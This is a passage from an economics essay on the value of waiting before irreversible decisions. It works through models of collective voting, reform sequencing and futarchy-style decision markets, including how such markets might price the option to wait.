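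Oil companies in Texas come closer to the conditions of the experiment, since they drill many wells and bear the losses from their own mistakes. Ryan Kellogg studied their decisions in a 2014 article. He used the prices of options on oil futures to estimate how volatile investors expected the oil price to be, and combined this estimate with detailed drilling records and a model of when a company should drill. He found that companies drilled less when they expected the oil price to become more volatile, as the theory predicts, and that the reduction was about as large as his model implied.

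This study is the best evidence that investors take the value of waiting into account, but it applies to a favourable case. The uncertainty was about the price of oil, which companies can observe every day, and the options market supplied a forecast of its volatility. The study also tested mainly how companies react to changes in volatility. A company could react correctly and still set its usual hurdle somewhat too high or too low.

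A company that times its wells to maximize its own profit may still drill too early for society. Unless it expects to pay for damage from spills or pollution, its calculation leaves out what others might learn about them. The government has to estimate the value of waiting for that information without a market price to guide it.

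## Whether later decision-makers will use the option

The two-period model assumes that whoever decides later will act on what people have learned by then. A government that puts off a dam for ten years cannot guarantee that its successors will do so. They may ignore the research, answer to different voters or have different goals.

Let q be the chance that the later decision uses the new information. Otherwise, the later government decides on today's beliefs, as if it had learned nothing. For the project that costs 1 and pays 4 or nothing, waiting is worth 1.5β if the government uses the news and β if it does not. On average, waiting is worth

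β(1 + q/2).

Acting now is worth 1. With β at 0.9, waiting is better only if q is above about 0.22. With β at 0.8, q must be above 0.5. The general rule is that the government should act now only if

NPV > SOV + q × QOV.

For the dam, the right-hand side is 10 + 30q and the NPV is 20, so waiting is better if q is above one third.

Both projects look good on average, so q here is the chance that officials will abandon a project after unfavourable findings. This may be much lower than the chance that they will read the findings.

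The threshold of 0.22 is fairly low because a government that ignores the news still adopts a project that is worth having on average. If it would block the project instead, the effect would be the same as losing the project to a rival, and q would have to be above 0.74. The project could be blocked because an opposing party has taken office, or because the people who would have adopted it no longer have any say, as some fear will happen if AI concentrates power.

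### When a group votes twice

Being able to wait never makes a single decision-maker worse off, but it can make a group worse off. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, model voters who can adopt an irreversible project now or vote on it again in a second period. In each period, the project benefits some voters and harms others. At the first vote, voters know whether they would gain in the first period, but they learn whether they would gain in the second period only just before the second vote.

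Suppose a large electorate considers a bad project that lasts two periods. In each period, winners gain 0.2 and losers lose 0.8. Each voter has an even chance of winning in each period, independently of the other, and nobody discounts the future. Someone who wins in the first period expects to lose 0.3 in the second, for an expected total loss of 0.1. If the first vote were final, everybody would reject the project.

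If a simple majority can revive the project in the second period, there is about an even chance that it will pass then, and that chance lowers each voter's payoff by 0.15 on average. Voters who win in the first period expect to lose only 0.1 if the project is adopted immediately, so they vote for it even though they expect it to harm them. The option to wait lowers the average voter's expected payoff from zero to about −0.38.

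A two-thirds rule solves this problem. In a large electorate, the share of winners will almost never reach two thirds, so nobody fears a revival and everybody votes against the project.

The same rule can also help a good project pass. If winners gain 0.8 and losers lose 0.2, people who lose in the first period still expect to gain 0.1 overall. Under simple majority rule they vote no, because waiting is worth 0.15 to them. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would have almost no chance of passing later, so they vote yes now and it passes unanimously.

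Messner and Polborn then suppose that the voters must choose one rule for all projects, with every split between winners' gains and losers' losses equally likely. Simple majority is the best rule if the first vote is final. If the group can wait, the best rule requires between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds of the votes, apart from rounding, and simple majority is the worst, even worse than unanimity. In groups of more than five, voters do better on average with a final vote under simple majority than with the option to wait under the best rule for that case.

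This result is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems. Voters in the model learn who will gain, but in a large electorate about half of them always gain, so the project's average benefit is clear from the start and the group has almost nothing useful to learn. The group would learn more from news that a wild valley contains a medicinal plant, because that would change the project's value for everyone. The loss from having the option also shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, provided the group uses the best rule.

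The two-thirds rule is not an irreversibility premium either, because Messner and Polborn find that a supermajority is still best when the group may be able to undo the project at no cost. In their example with 51 voters, the best requirement rises from 34 votes when the project is permanent to 36 or 37 when free reversal is likely. Undoing a project takes the same majority as approving it, so a high requirement also protects good projects from repeal.

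### Why voters may refuse to learn

Voters can also be too reluctant to try something new. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy that benefits everyone equally and a reform that benefits only some people. Voters learn by doing, since the reform has to be in force for them to discover whether they benefit from it.

Each voter faces two dangers. In what Strulovici calls the "loser trap", the reform hurts her but a majority of winners keeps it in place. In "winner frustration", she discovers that the reform benefits her, but the majority ends it. A person who controlled every later vote would face neither danger and would experiment for longer.

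An example with three voters shows how this can make even free information unwelcome. The safe policy pays everyone 1 a year. The reform pays winners 1.2 and losers nothing, and each voter has an even chance of winning. A free one-day trial would show all three whether they would win or lose, and a majority would then choose permanently between the two policies.

| Winners | Chance | Majority's choice | Average payoff |
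| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None or one | 1/2 | Safe policy | 1 |
| Two | 3/8 | Reform | 0.8 |
| Three | 1/8 | Reform | 1.2 |

The expected payoff after the trial is 0.95, so all three voters refuse the trial. If the reform needed a unanimous vote, the two winners in the second row could not impose it, and the trial would be worth 1.025. But unanimity can also block good reforms. If winners received 2 instead of 1.2, the trial would be worth 1.25 under majority rule and only 1.125 under unanimity.

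Strulovici proves that no fixed voting rule is best in every case. In his main model, people can learn for certain that they are winners, but losers only grow more pessimistic. Majority rule then always leads to less experimentation than would maximise total welfare. The group can correct this by setting a schedule at the start that raises the number of votes needed to continue the reform, since a good reform should gain more known winners over time. This works only if the group can commit to the schedule, because if voters choose each new requirement as they go along, those who are still unsure may ignore the interests of those who have already won.

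The bias can reverse when people discover only that they are losers, because those who remain hopeful may continue a reform for too long. Strulovici also finds that when people's prospects are independent, members of a very large group vote as if learning had no value, because each has almost no influence over how the group will use the information.

The theory may exaggerate how much a better voting rule would help. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) compared majority rule in the laboratory with a rule that allowed no votes in the middle of the trial. That rule was best in theory for the paper's simpler model, but groups did better under simple majority.

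#### Reforms that most people would come to support

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how uncertainty about who will gain can stop a reform that would benefit most people. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are in export industries and 60 are in industries protected by tariffs. If the tariffs were removed, each export worker would gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 would move to export industries and also gain 0.2, while 40 would lose 0.2. The reform would therefore benefit 60 people, and total gains would exceed total losses.

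But none of the 60 workers in protected industries knows which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-third chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-thirds chance of losing the same amount, for an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote against the reform. Nobody in the example is risk-averse or irrational, and everyone knows that a majority would approve of the reform afterwards.

Voters can make the opposite mistake and adopt a reform that turns out to harm most of them, but they then see the results and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing new and have no reason to change their votes. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this asymmetry creates a bias towards the status quo.

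They cite trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business. Businesses later became the reforms' strongest defenders. This fits the model, but later support does not prove that the opposition was a mistake. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the article, points out that reform encourages people to move into the activities it favours. They may then vote to keep a reform that they would have rejected even if they had known from the start how it would affect them.

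In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, nobody learns anything by waiting, so quasi-option value is zero. A premium for waiting would only make a useful reform even harder to pass.

### When the chance of reversal helps

In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) studied the large economic reforms in Eastern Europe after communism. They compared a "big bang", which introduces every reform at once, with a gradual programme. People may accept a first step more readily if they can see how it goes and reverse it before that becomes too expensive.

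Suppose a full programme will bring everyone either a gain of 10 or a loss of 12, with equal odds, and nobody can undo it. Voters expect to lose 1 on average, so they reject it. Now suppose a first stage would reveal the outcome, and abandoning the programme after that stage would leave everyone with a loss of 3. The gradual programme would then be worth half of 10 minus half of 3, or 3.5, before subtracting any loss from delay, and voters would accept it.

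Fernandez and Rodrik found that the prospect of repeal can turn voters against a reform. Workers may have to pay to retrain before they can benefit from it. If they expect a majority to repeal it soon afterwards, they may vote against it even though they would have supported a permanent version.

The two results differ partly because voters expect to share the same outcome in one case but not the other. In the gradual programme above, everyone succeeds or fails together, so each voter can expect the others to stop a failure and continue a success. When a reform divides people into winners and losers, a majority may later repeal it and destroy large gains for the minority. A government should therefore assume a higher q for news about a common danger, such as whether a chemical is toxic to everyone, than for news about how a policy divides its benefits.

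Gradual reform can also become harder to reverse as it proceeds. Dewatripont and Roland argue that governments should order the steps of a reform so that each builds support for the next. They also wrote in an earlier working paper that gradual reform may encourage so much investment that later governments are less likely to reverse it. This helps a good programme survive, but it means that the government should do most of its learning in the early stages.

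A slow start can also produce misleading evidence. In a World Bank paper, Van Wijnbergen argues against lifting price controls gradually. If people expect prices to rise further, they hoard goods, and the resulting shortages may make the reform look like a failure and bring down the government before it can finish. Voters would then be reacting to new information about the slow method, not about free prices.

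### Laws that change only occasionally

Repealing a law does not recover the time and money spent making it. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004), Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei therefore treat lawmaking as an investment that a legislature may do better to postpone when it is unsure how conditions will change.

Mittenzwei, Bullock and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Policy Making*, drop the assumption that policies are irreversible. In their model, the government can change a policy in either direction, but every change requires costly negotiations, and larger changes cost more. The government therefore leaves the policy alone when conditions change slightly and reforms it only occasionally. They illustrate this with the European Union's support price for wheat around the time of its 1992 farm reform. In one case, the world price falls to about €70 a tonne.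 The best support price would then be €140 if negotiation were free, but with negotiation costs it is better to leave it at about €220.

Mittenzwei and colleagues had no measurements of these costs and chose the values themselves, so the illustration does not show how much inertia in farm policy comes from them. It also provides little evidence about the value of learning, because the pauses in the simulation come from the cost of changing policy. Making the world price more uncertain without changing its average has no effect on when the simulated government plans to negotiate.

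Such pauses still reduce the value of waiting, because a government that turns down a project may not get another chance to consider it for years. For the 4-or-nothing project with β at 0.9, waiting for certain news is worth 1.35 if the next decision comes after one period, 1.09 after three and 0.98 after four. If the legislature will not return to the subject for four periods, acting now is better even if q is 1.

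A government that expects its opponents to win the next election has another reason to act quickly. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, a paper on the same reforms in Eastern Europe, describes how supporters of a big bang hoped that speed would constrain the next government. If the opponents would always block the 4-or-nothing project, the threshold of 0.74 applies to the governing party's chance of staying in office.

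The public may see this differently from the governing party. If the opponents would block the project whatever the evidence, waiting has little value, which is a valid reason to act early. But if they would block it only after bad news, a change of government does not reduce q, and rushing the project through would destroy an option that the next government would have used well.

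## What the prices in a decision market already include

A decision market's rejection price, which forecasts welfare if the government turns a policy down, may already include the value of waiting, depending on the terms of the bets.

### How the bets work

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) proposes that elected representatives define national welfare as a number between zero and one. A bank then sells certificates in pairs, at $1 a pair. One certificate pays $1 if the government adopts a proposed policy, and the other pays $1 if it does not. The bank takes no risk because exactly one certificate in each pair will pay.

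A third certificate, the welfare asset, pays the final welfare figure in dollars, but only if the government adopts the policy. Traders pay for it with adoption certificates. Someone who gives 0.60 of a certificate gains five cents if the government adopts the policy and welfare is 0.65. If the government rejects the policy, the asset and the adoption certificate are both worthless, so the bet is in effect called off. The going rate, here 0.60, is the adoption price, and a second market sets the rejection price in the same way. Because some bets may run for decades, Hanson would pay them in inflation-indexed bonds or shares of a stock index fund.

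*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives a simpler version, in which traders bet on what GDP will be in ten years, in trillions of dollars, with and without a bank bailout. Over two weeks, the price averages 24.94 with a bailout and 26.20 without one. The government therefore leaves the banks alone, the organisers reverse every trade in the bailout market, and the other bets pay out in ten years. Buterin's rules don't cancel those bets if the government bails out the banks in year three, so the 26.20 is a forecast of GDP after a rejection now, including the effects of whatever the government may do later.

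Hanson's rule is to adopt a policy when the market "clearly" favours it. In the 2007 paper's example, the gap between the two prices must be at least twice the bid–ask spread (the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell) in both markets, on average, in each of two consecutive weeks. In his later blog post *Futarchy Details*, Hanson would instead fit a statistical model to the prices and adopt the policy only if the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both margins protect only against noise in the prices.

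Hanson proposes a safeguard for decisions that are expensive to undo. A second market forecasts welfare as representatives will define it in a year, and it can veto a policy that looks harmful by that definition. This would catch errors in the measure of welfare. If a policy turns out badly because traders lacked information, Hanson expects the market to recommend reversing it, but that doesn't help when the policy is irreversible, as with building a dam.

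### What a rejection bet forecasts

The project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing shows how much the terms matter. The prices below are illustrative calculations, not figures from Hanson or a real market. If the odds are even, β is 0.9, everyone will learn the payoff next period, and welfare is zero without the project, the adoption price is 1.

| Terms | Rejection price | Market's choice | True value of rejecting now |
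| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal can return, and the bet counts all later welfare | 1.35 | Wait | 1.35 |
| Rejection is final | 0 | Adopt | 0 |
| The proposal can return, but organisers cancel the bet if it later passes | 0 | Adopt | 1.35 |
| The proposal can return, but the bet counts only welfare before the news | 0 | Adopt | 1.35 |

Under the terms in the first row, traders expect the government to adopt the project next period only if it yields 4, so the price equals the full value of waiting, 1.35. The government waits even though nobody has calculated a premium. If traders doubt that officials will use the news, the price falls to 0.9 + 0.45q, where q is the chance that officials will use it.

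Hanson's design comes closest to these terms. Each proposal specifies a short period during which it can pass, and his rule compares approving it in that period with not approving it. The rule doesn't stop anyone from paying the fee and proposing it again.

If rejection is final, the rejection price of zero is an accurate forecast, and adopting the project is the right choice. A premium would do harm by blocking the project, which would leave the country with nothing instead of 1. The country could recover the lost 0.35 by changing the law so that rejected proposals can return.

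In the last two rows, the government could wait and do better, but the bets leave this out.

### Bets that leave out what happens later

Cancelling the rejection bets when a policy passes later removes the value of waiting from their price, though it may seem to make sense because those bets are meant to estimate what happens without the policy. The only bets left are those in worlds where the government never adopted it. For the 4-or-nothing project, these are the worlds in which it would have paid nothing, so the price is zero.

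For the dam, the same term causes the opposite error. A government that waits will give up the dam for good only if the wild valley proves to be worth 160. Adding the 10 from the first decade gives a rejection price of 170, although waiting is worth only 140. If the dam produced 60 in its first decade instead of 20, building it now would be worth 160 and would be the right choice, but the market would reject it. A fixed premium cannot correct for this term, because the term makes the rejection price too low for one project and too high for another.

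The result also depends on the period over which the bets count welfare. If they covered only the first decade, the dam would score 20 and the wild valley 10, so the dam would pass. Buterin's bets count GDP in a single year, so they would miss nearly all the benefit of research that takes ten years to finish. A short period can also count against acting now. If the 4-or-nothing project cost 1 today and its benefits came after the bets had paid out, the adoption price would be −1 and the project would not pass.

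Hanson's simplest measure avoids this problem by averaging welfare over the indefinite future, discounted at a few percent a year. But agencies would have to calculate welfare under every old definition forever. He suggests instead averaging the next twenty years and adding some weight for welfare as officials will define it at the end of that time. The added term is essential because, at a discount rate of 3%, about 55% of the weight in an indefinite average falls after year twenty.

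Lengthening the scoring period does not make prices include the risk of extinction, the most irreversible outcome, because nobody would be left to collect on the bets. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises welfare from 50 to 54. Traders consider only the outcomes in which bets pay, so the adoption price is 54, although expected welfare is 48.6 if extinction counts as zero. Hanson acknowledges this problem and suggests that agencies estimate afterwards how close the country came to destruction and include that risk in the measure of welfare.

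### Counting the value of waiting twice

If β is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9. When the bets count all later welfare and the proposal can return, the adoption price is 1 and the rejection price is 0.9, so the government correctly goes ahead. If an official calculates a quasi-option value of 0.3 and adds it to the rejection price because the project is irreversible, the total becomes 1.2 and the government waits. The country then gets 0.9 instead of 1 because the official counted the value of learning twice.

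The official has applied only half of Traeger's rule, which is meant for a different comparison. The rule requires a project's NPV to exceed QOV plus SOV, where NPV compares acting now with never acting. The gap between the two market prices equals that NPV only if traders expect that a rejected project will never go ahead. If they expect the government to wait and learn, the gap already compares acting now with waiting, so it only needs to exceed zero.

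| What the rejection price assumes (β = 0.6) | Rejection price | Amount to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government will never adopt the project | 0 | 0.9 (SOV and QOV) |
| It will adopt the project next period, whatever the news | 0.6 | 0.3 (QOV) |
| It will adopt the project next period only if the news is good | 0.9 | 0 |

These additions are right only if the government will use the news. If traders correctly expect officials to ignore it, a price of 0.6 needs no adjustment.

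Even with the right terms, traders may misprice what happens after a rejection. Buterin imagines an analyst who expects a company's shares to be worth $7.20 in a year if its chief executive stays, give or take $2.50, and thinks that the executive adds about eight cents to this. The market prices are $7.70 if the executive stays and $7.40 if not, a gap of 30 cents that the analyst thinks is much too large. But the analyst can't easily profit from this. The executive will almost certainly stay, so the organisers will probably cancel one side of the trade, leaving the analyst with a large bet on the whole company. Buterin concludes that futarchy suits large decisions better than small ones.

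The same problem affects how the market prices the value of waiting. When a policy looks nearly certain to pass, bets on what would happen if it were rejected will almost certainly be called off, so traders have little reason to study what the government would learn by waiting.

### A policy that will soon pass anyway

In an addendum to *Futarchy Details*, Hanson worries that the rejection price may include too much of the value of later adoption. If traders expect a rejected policy to pass soon anyway, the two prices will be close, perhaps too close to count as clearly different. Suppose β is 0.9 and no news is coming. Adopting the 4-or-nothing project is worth 1 now and 0.9 next period, a gap of 0.1. If the rule requires a gap of 0.2, the project is rejected.

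Hanson would first use the market to decide on a commitment not to adopt the project for a long time if it fails in the next round. He expects a large price gap in favor of this commitment. With the commitment in place, the project's rejection price would drop to about zero, and the project would pass easily.

The first step does not work with these figures. With the commitment, the project passes now and is worth 1. Without it, the project passes next period and is worth 0.9. Traders who foresee this will set prices for adopting and rejecting the commitment that also differ by only 0.1, which is again too small. The original problem is also less serious than it looks, because if the project kept failing, traders would stop expecting it to pass soon, and the rejection price would fall until the gap was large enough.

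When news is coming, the commitment would destroy the value of waiting, because the government would adopt the project at once and get 1 instead of waiting and getting 1.35. Traders should therefore vote the commitment down. The danger is that an organisation might make the commitment a standing rule, so that every rejection lasts for years. Such a rule would produce large, clear price gaps by removing the option to learn.

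### Decision selection bias

The calculations so far assume that nobody learns anything between the last trade and the decision. Suppose traders bet on the 4-or-nothing project today, researchers publish its payoff next week, and the government decides the day after. Traders know the government will adopt the project only if it pays 4, so the adoption price is 3. An official who sees this price today may think adopting the project immediately would gain 3, but it would gain only 1.

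This is decision selection bias. The traders are right that the project will gain 3 in the cases where the government adopts it. But the official would be crediting immediate adoption with a benefit that comes from waiting for the research. News that could change the decision causes both the bias and QOV. A comment on *Futarchy Details* warns that a proposer could exploit the bias by announcing that important information will come out while the market is open.

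In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says that the bias arises when somebody decides using information that appeared after traders set the price. The information may also be private. His post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company whose board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The traders know that the board will keep the executive only if this is better for the shares, so they price each option by the cases in which the board would choose it. In Hanson's worst case, the prices favour keeping the executive although the traders' own information favours dismissal. He found that such reversals were rare when he tried other relationships between the two share values, but this geometric exercise gives little evidence of how often real boards or governments hold such information.

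#### The two coins

The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that letting the market make the decision does not remove the bias. Suppose traders bet on two coins, and the organisers will flip only the one with the higher price. A bet on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and the organisers refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B, because if other people find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and everyone who bet on it will get a refund.

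Bolton Bailey tried this as an experiment. Twenty-four hours before the market closed, traders learned what coin B was. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, they bid B far above A before then, and the prices were right by the close. Dynomight then proposed a version without a fixed closing date. Every day there would be a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what B is.

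In this version the bias can last until the decision. Half the time the market closes before anyone learns what B is, and the organisers flip B because its price is higher. The other half of the time everyone learns what B is first, and the organisers flip it only if it always lands heads. They flip B in 79.5% of all cases and get heads from it in 59% of all cases, so a bet on B is worth about 74 cents. Choosing B by mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be much larger, because B would still trade above A if its chance of being the always-heads coin were only 43%.

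Hanson agrees that prices would mislead in both versions. He responds that organisers should not run markets in which news can arrive between the price and the decision.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can solve the problem. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if a bet stands, but disagree about what the policy would do in the cases where the organisers cancel the bet. They will value the bet equally whatever the payouts are, so the price cannot reflect their disagreement. This matters only if the cancelled cases differ from the others in some way that the traders have not yet priced in.

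One reader replied that a trader who pushes a coin's price above the threshold cannot assume somebody else has checked the coin. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows nobody will bid afterwards, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid. Hanson's remedy is to pay larger subsidies for trading shortly before the organisers measure the prices, so that traders have a reason to reveal what they know by then.

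#### Whether futarchy is "parasitic"

Some critics go further and call futarchy "parasitic". They argue that traders will use its bets to gamble on the state of the economy, and that the resulting bad policies will harm the public. Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, with equal odds, and a proposed monument would lower welfare by 1. If traders believe that the government will build it in good times and reject it in bad times, the adoption price is 99 and the rejection price is 60, so the monument passes.

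This belief would soon become inaccurate, because a market with those prices would approve the monument in bad times too. Approval would then no longer be a sign of good times, so the adoption price should fall to 79. The rejection price is harder to correct because, if the monument always passes, the organisers cancel every rejection bet and nobody loses money by pricing them at 60.

If 5% of successful policies were rejected at random, as Hanson proposes, rejection bets would sometimes pay. They would pay 80 on average, so their price would rise above 79 and the monument would fail. It would also fail if prices reflected traders' knowledge of the economy before the decision, because the adoption and rejection prices would then be 99 and 100 in good times, or 59 and 60 in bad times. The claim that futarchy must always reward such policies is therefore too strong, but markets do have a weakness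 when one side's bets almost never pay.

Random rejection does much less when the decision depends on information that traders lack. If officials privately know the state of the economy and approve monuments only in good times, randomly rejecting 5% of the monuments they would otherwise approve raises the rejection price from 60 to only about 62, compared with an unbiased price of 80. In this case, the bets would have to stand only when the decision was random, a possibility raised in a comment on *Decision Selection Bias*.

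Hanson has described a scheme in which the government would roll two dice and, if both came up one, flip a coin to decide on the policy. Traders would bet on what would happen in that case. This removes the bias but has two drawbacks.

- **Random adoption:** A coin might commit the country to a permanent policy that everyone expects to be harmful. Random rejection is much cheaper if the proposal can return. For the 4-or-nothing project with β at 0.6, it costs 0.1.
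- **Idle money:** Suppose the bets stand only 1% of the time. A trader who sees a ten-cent error on a $1 bet can expect to earn a tenth of a cent from it, while tying up the dollar for a year at 4% costs four cents. Manipulators can then move the price cheaply, because few people will bet against them. One possible remedy is to let the same dollar back bets in a hundred markets, of which only one will stand.

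For irreversible policies, Hanson's other remedies are more attractive than random rejection. Officials who hold unpublished studies of the valley could trade on them or publish them before the market closes, and the decision could be made at a time everyone knows in advance. These measures also protect the adoption price, which random rejection does not correct.

### Setting the date of the decision

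The forecasting firm FutureSearch lists four conditions under which it treats a conditional forecast as a forecast of a decision's effects. A specific person must be making the decision, that person must supply the context, the decision must be soon, and it must be hard to reverse. Approving a dam meets the last condition, but rejecting one does not, because a government can reject a dam in March and approve it in June. In a market on an irreversible policy, it is therefore clear what adoption means but not what rejection means, unless the market also specifies when the government may decide again.

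In his reply to Dynomight, Hanson proposes that when nobody is sure of the best time to decide, a separate market be held just before each possible decision date, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, the choices would be coin A, coin B and waiting. He offers this as a fix for selection bias, but it also makes clear what the government would be waiting for.

Suppose the government can adopt the 4-or-nothing project on the first of January this year or next, and the research will come out in between. Next January the adoption price will be either 3 or −1, and the rejection price will be zero. The government will choose the higher of the two prices, which is 3 half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 1.5. More generally, the price of waiting today should be

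welfare until the next decision + β × average of the higher price at the next decision.

With β at 0.9, this gives 1.35, the same as in the two-period model, and the government waits. With β at 0.6, it gives 0.9, and the government goes ahead. Traders don't need a theory of option value to reach these prices, but they have to forecast next year's market, including the chance that it will be too noisy or too thinly traded to lead to a good choice.

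Noise is also a reason for more care with irreversible policies. If random trades make a bad dam look slightly better than waiting and the government builds it, the government cannot correct the mistake at the next date, as it could a mistaken rejection. Even a well-designed rejection bet may leave out the value of waiting for a more reliable price, because the traders are forecasting welfare and may not allow for errors in their own market.

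## Ways for a decision market to price waiting

A decision market could account for the value of waiting in at least four ways. The organisers could let traders bet on waiting as a separate choice, or sell them an option on next year's decision. They could also require a larger price gap before adopting policies that are hard to undo, or make proposers post a bond to pay for undoing them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have run a decision market with any of these features, although American regulators have long required bonds from companies that drill or log.

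### Betting on waiting as a separate choice

Suppose the market has three branches: adopt the policy now, decide again on a fixed date by a stated rule, or never adopt it. Traders bet on welfare in each branch. The government takes the branch with the highest price, and the organisers cancel the bets on the other two. This adds a "never" branch and a stated rule to Hanson's idea of holding a market just before each possible decision date.

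For the 4-or-nothing project with β at 0.9, the prices would be 1 for adopting now, 1.35 for deciding again next year and zero for never adopting, so the government waits. Subtracting the price of never adopting from the other two gives the project's NPV for adopting now and SOV plus QOV for deciding again next year. Choosing the highest price therefore applies Traeger's rule, and adding a premium would count the value of waiting twice.

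These prices can't show how much of the 1.35 comes from learning. That would require a fourth branch, in which the government commits today to adopting the project next year whatever the research finds. That branch is worth 0.9, and subtracting this from 1.35 gives the QOV of 0.45. But no sensible government would choose it, since deciding again next year allows the same adoption and also lets the government drop the project after bad news. The organisers would therefore always cancel the branch's bets, and its price would mean little. If they sometimes chose the branch at random to make the bets count, the government would have to build projects it already knew to be worthless.

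The "never" branch has a milder form of the same problem. Being able to decide again later is usually at least as good as choosing never, so bets on never will usually be called off. The exception is when leaving the question open causes harm. If a valley may be flooded in ten years, nobody will build a hotel there, and ruling out the dam for good could be the best choice. But governments find it hard to promise "never". Hanson notes that they can mostly commit only through devices such as posting bonds or risking their reputation, and futarchy's basic rule does not change this.

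Without a fixed date and a stated rule, the price of deciding again could fall from 1.35 towards 0.9, or lower if traders doubted that the government would ever return to the subject. Organisers who don't know the best date could offer several, but this would spread the same traders over more markets.

Thin trading makes manipulation easier. Suppose one trader knows that adopting now is worth 1.2, although its price is 1. If she buys adoption bets until the price reaches 1.2, the government still waits and she gets her money back. If she also pushes the price of waiting below 1.2, the government adopts the project and her adoption bets pay off. The organisers cancel the bets she used to push down the price of waiting, so they cost her nothing. The country loses 0.15 because the government adopted instead of waiting.

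*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that certain decision markets can reward this behaviour even when the trader does not care which option wins. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson finds the problem hard to take seriously when many traders compete. He is probably right about busy markets, because other traders would buy the underpriced bets on waiting. But a market with three or more branches is more likely to have a branch that few people watch.

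### An option on next year's price gap

Another approach is to trade a contract that pays out in a year if the government waits. It pays the amount by which the adoption price at that time exceeds the price of never adopting, or nothing if the adoption price is lower. This is a call option on the gap between the two prices, and the value of waiting is its average payoff multiplied by β.

Call next year's gap G, and suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average payoff is then

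E[max(G, 0)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x.

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, μ/σ is 0.5, Φ is 0.6915 and φ is 0.3521. The average payoff is 0.6915 + 2 × 0.3521, or about 1.40. If adopting now is worth 1, waiting a year is better when β exceeds about 0.72. In the next table, the mean stays at 1 and the standard deviation varies.

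| Standard deviation of next year's gap | Average payoff | Waiting is better if β exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.47 |

The standard deviation, like the volatility in McDonald and Siegel's formula, must cover only what people will learn, here within the year. If that accounts for only half of the variance, the correct standard deviation is 1.41 instead of 2, the average payoff falls to 1.20, and β must exceed 0.83.

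The 4-or-nothing project also has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, but it has two equally likely outcomes rather than a bell curve, so its option pays 1.5 on average instead of 1.40. An analyst has to assume a distribution, whereas traders can use whatever they know about the project.

Options can also price QOV by itself. For a project that looks good on average, QOV is the value of a put option on the same gap, which pays when never adopting has the higher price. If the gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the put pays about 0.40 on average, so QOV is 0.40β. Traders price only the losses, so nobody has to choose a branch that ignores the news.

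#### Why the traded price may differ from the average payoff

No one can observe the true gap, because the country will either adopt the policy or not, so the option has to settle on next year's market prices. Traders get their money back in a year, but errors in those prices also add to the option's value. Suppose real news gives the gap a standard deviation of 2, and random mispricing adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error raises the option's average payoff from 1.40 to 1.48. But the government will act on the same faulty prices, so waiting is worth only 1.32β. If β is between 0.68 and 0.76, the option makes waiting look better when the government should act now.

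Someone who holds many of these options can also profit by pushing up the adoption price on the day they settle. Averaging the price over several weeks would make this more expensive.

Even if next year's prices are accurate, today's option price may not equal the average payoff.

- **Interest:** At an interest rate of 4%, traders who pay cash today for an average payoff of 1.40 next year will offer about 1.34. An official who multiplies this price by β discounts the payoff twice.
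- **Risk:** Hanson points out that asset prices give less weight to states of the world in which assets in general do well. An option on a policy that works best in a boom would therefore be too cheap. A dealer in share options can offset much of the risk by trading the shares, but here the dealer would have to trade in the conditional markets, which may be thin.
- **Selection:** The organisers cancel the option if the government adopts the policy now, so decision selection bias can distort its price too.

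### A charge for policies that are hard to undo

Officials could instead sort proposals into classes by how hard they are to reverse. They would then adopt a proposal only if its adoption price exceeded its rejection price by at least the amount set for its class. Separate markets could help officials classify a proposal by forecasting what it would cost to reverse and how long that would take.

The charge is easy to explain, but its correct size depends on what the two prices already include. Suppose traders in the valley example assume that if the government rejects the dam now, it will never build it, so the rejection price is 100. The table gives the charge that would lead to the right decision for different costs of removing the dam after ten years.

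| Cost of removing the dam | Charge if the adoption price ignores removal | Charge if the adoption price allows for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 or more | 40 | 40 |

In the middle column, the adoption price is 120 whatever removal costs, so the charge has to rise with that cost, as a charge by class is meant to do. In the right-hand column, traders expect the government to remove the dam whenever that is worthwhile. The adoption price therefore falls from 150 to 120 as removal becomes more expensive, and a charge that also rose with the cost would penalise the dam twice. If the rejection price also allows for building the dam later, no charge is needed.

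A charge set by class also stays the same when there is nothing to learn, even though the right charge for a permanent dam would then be 10 instead of 40.

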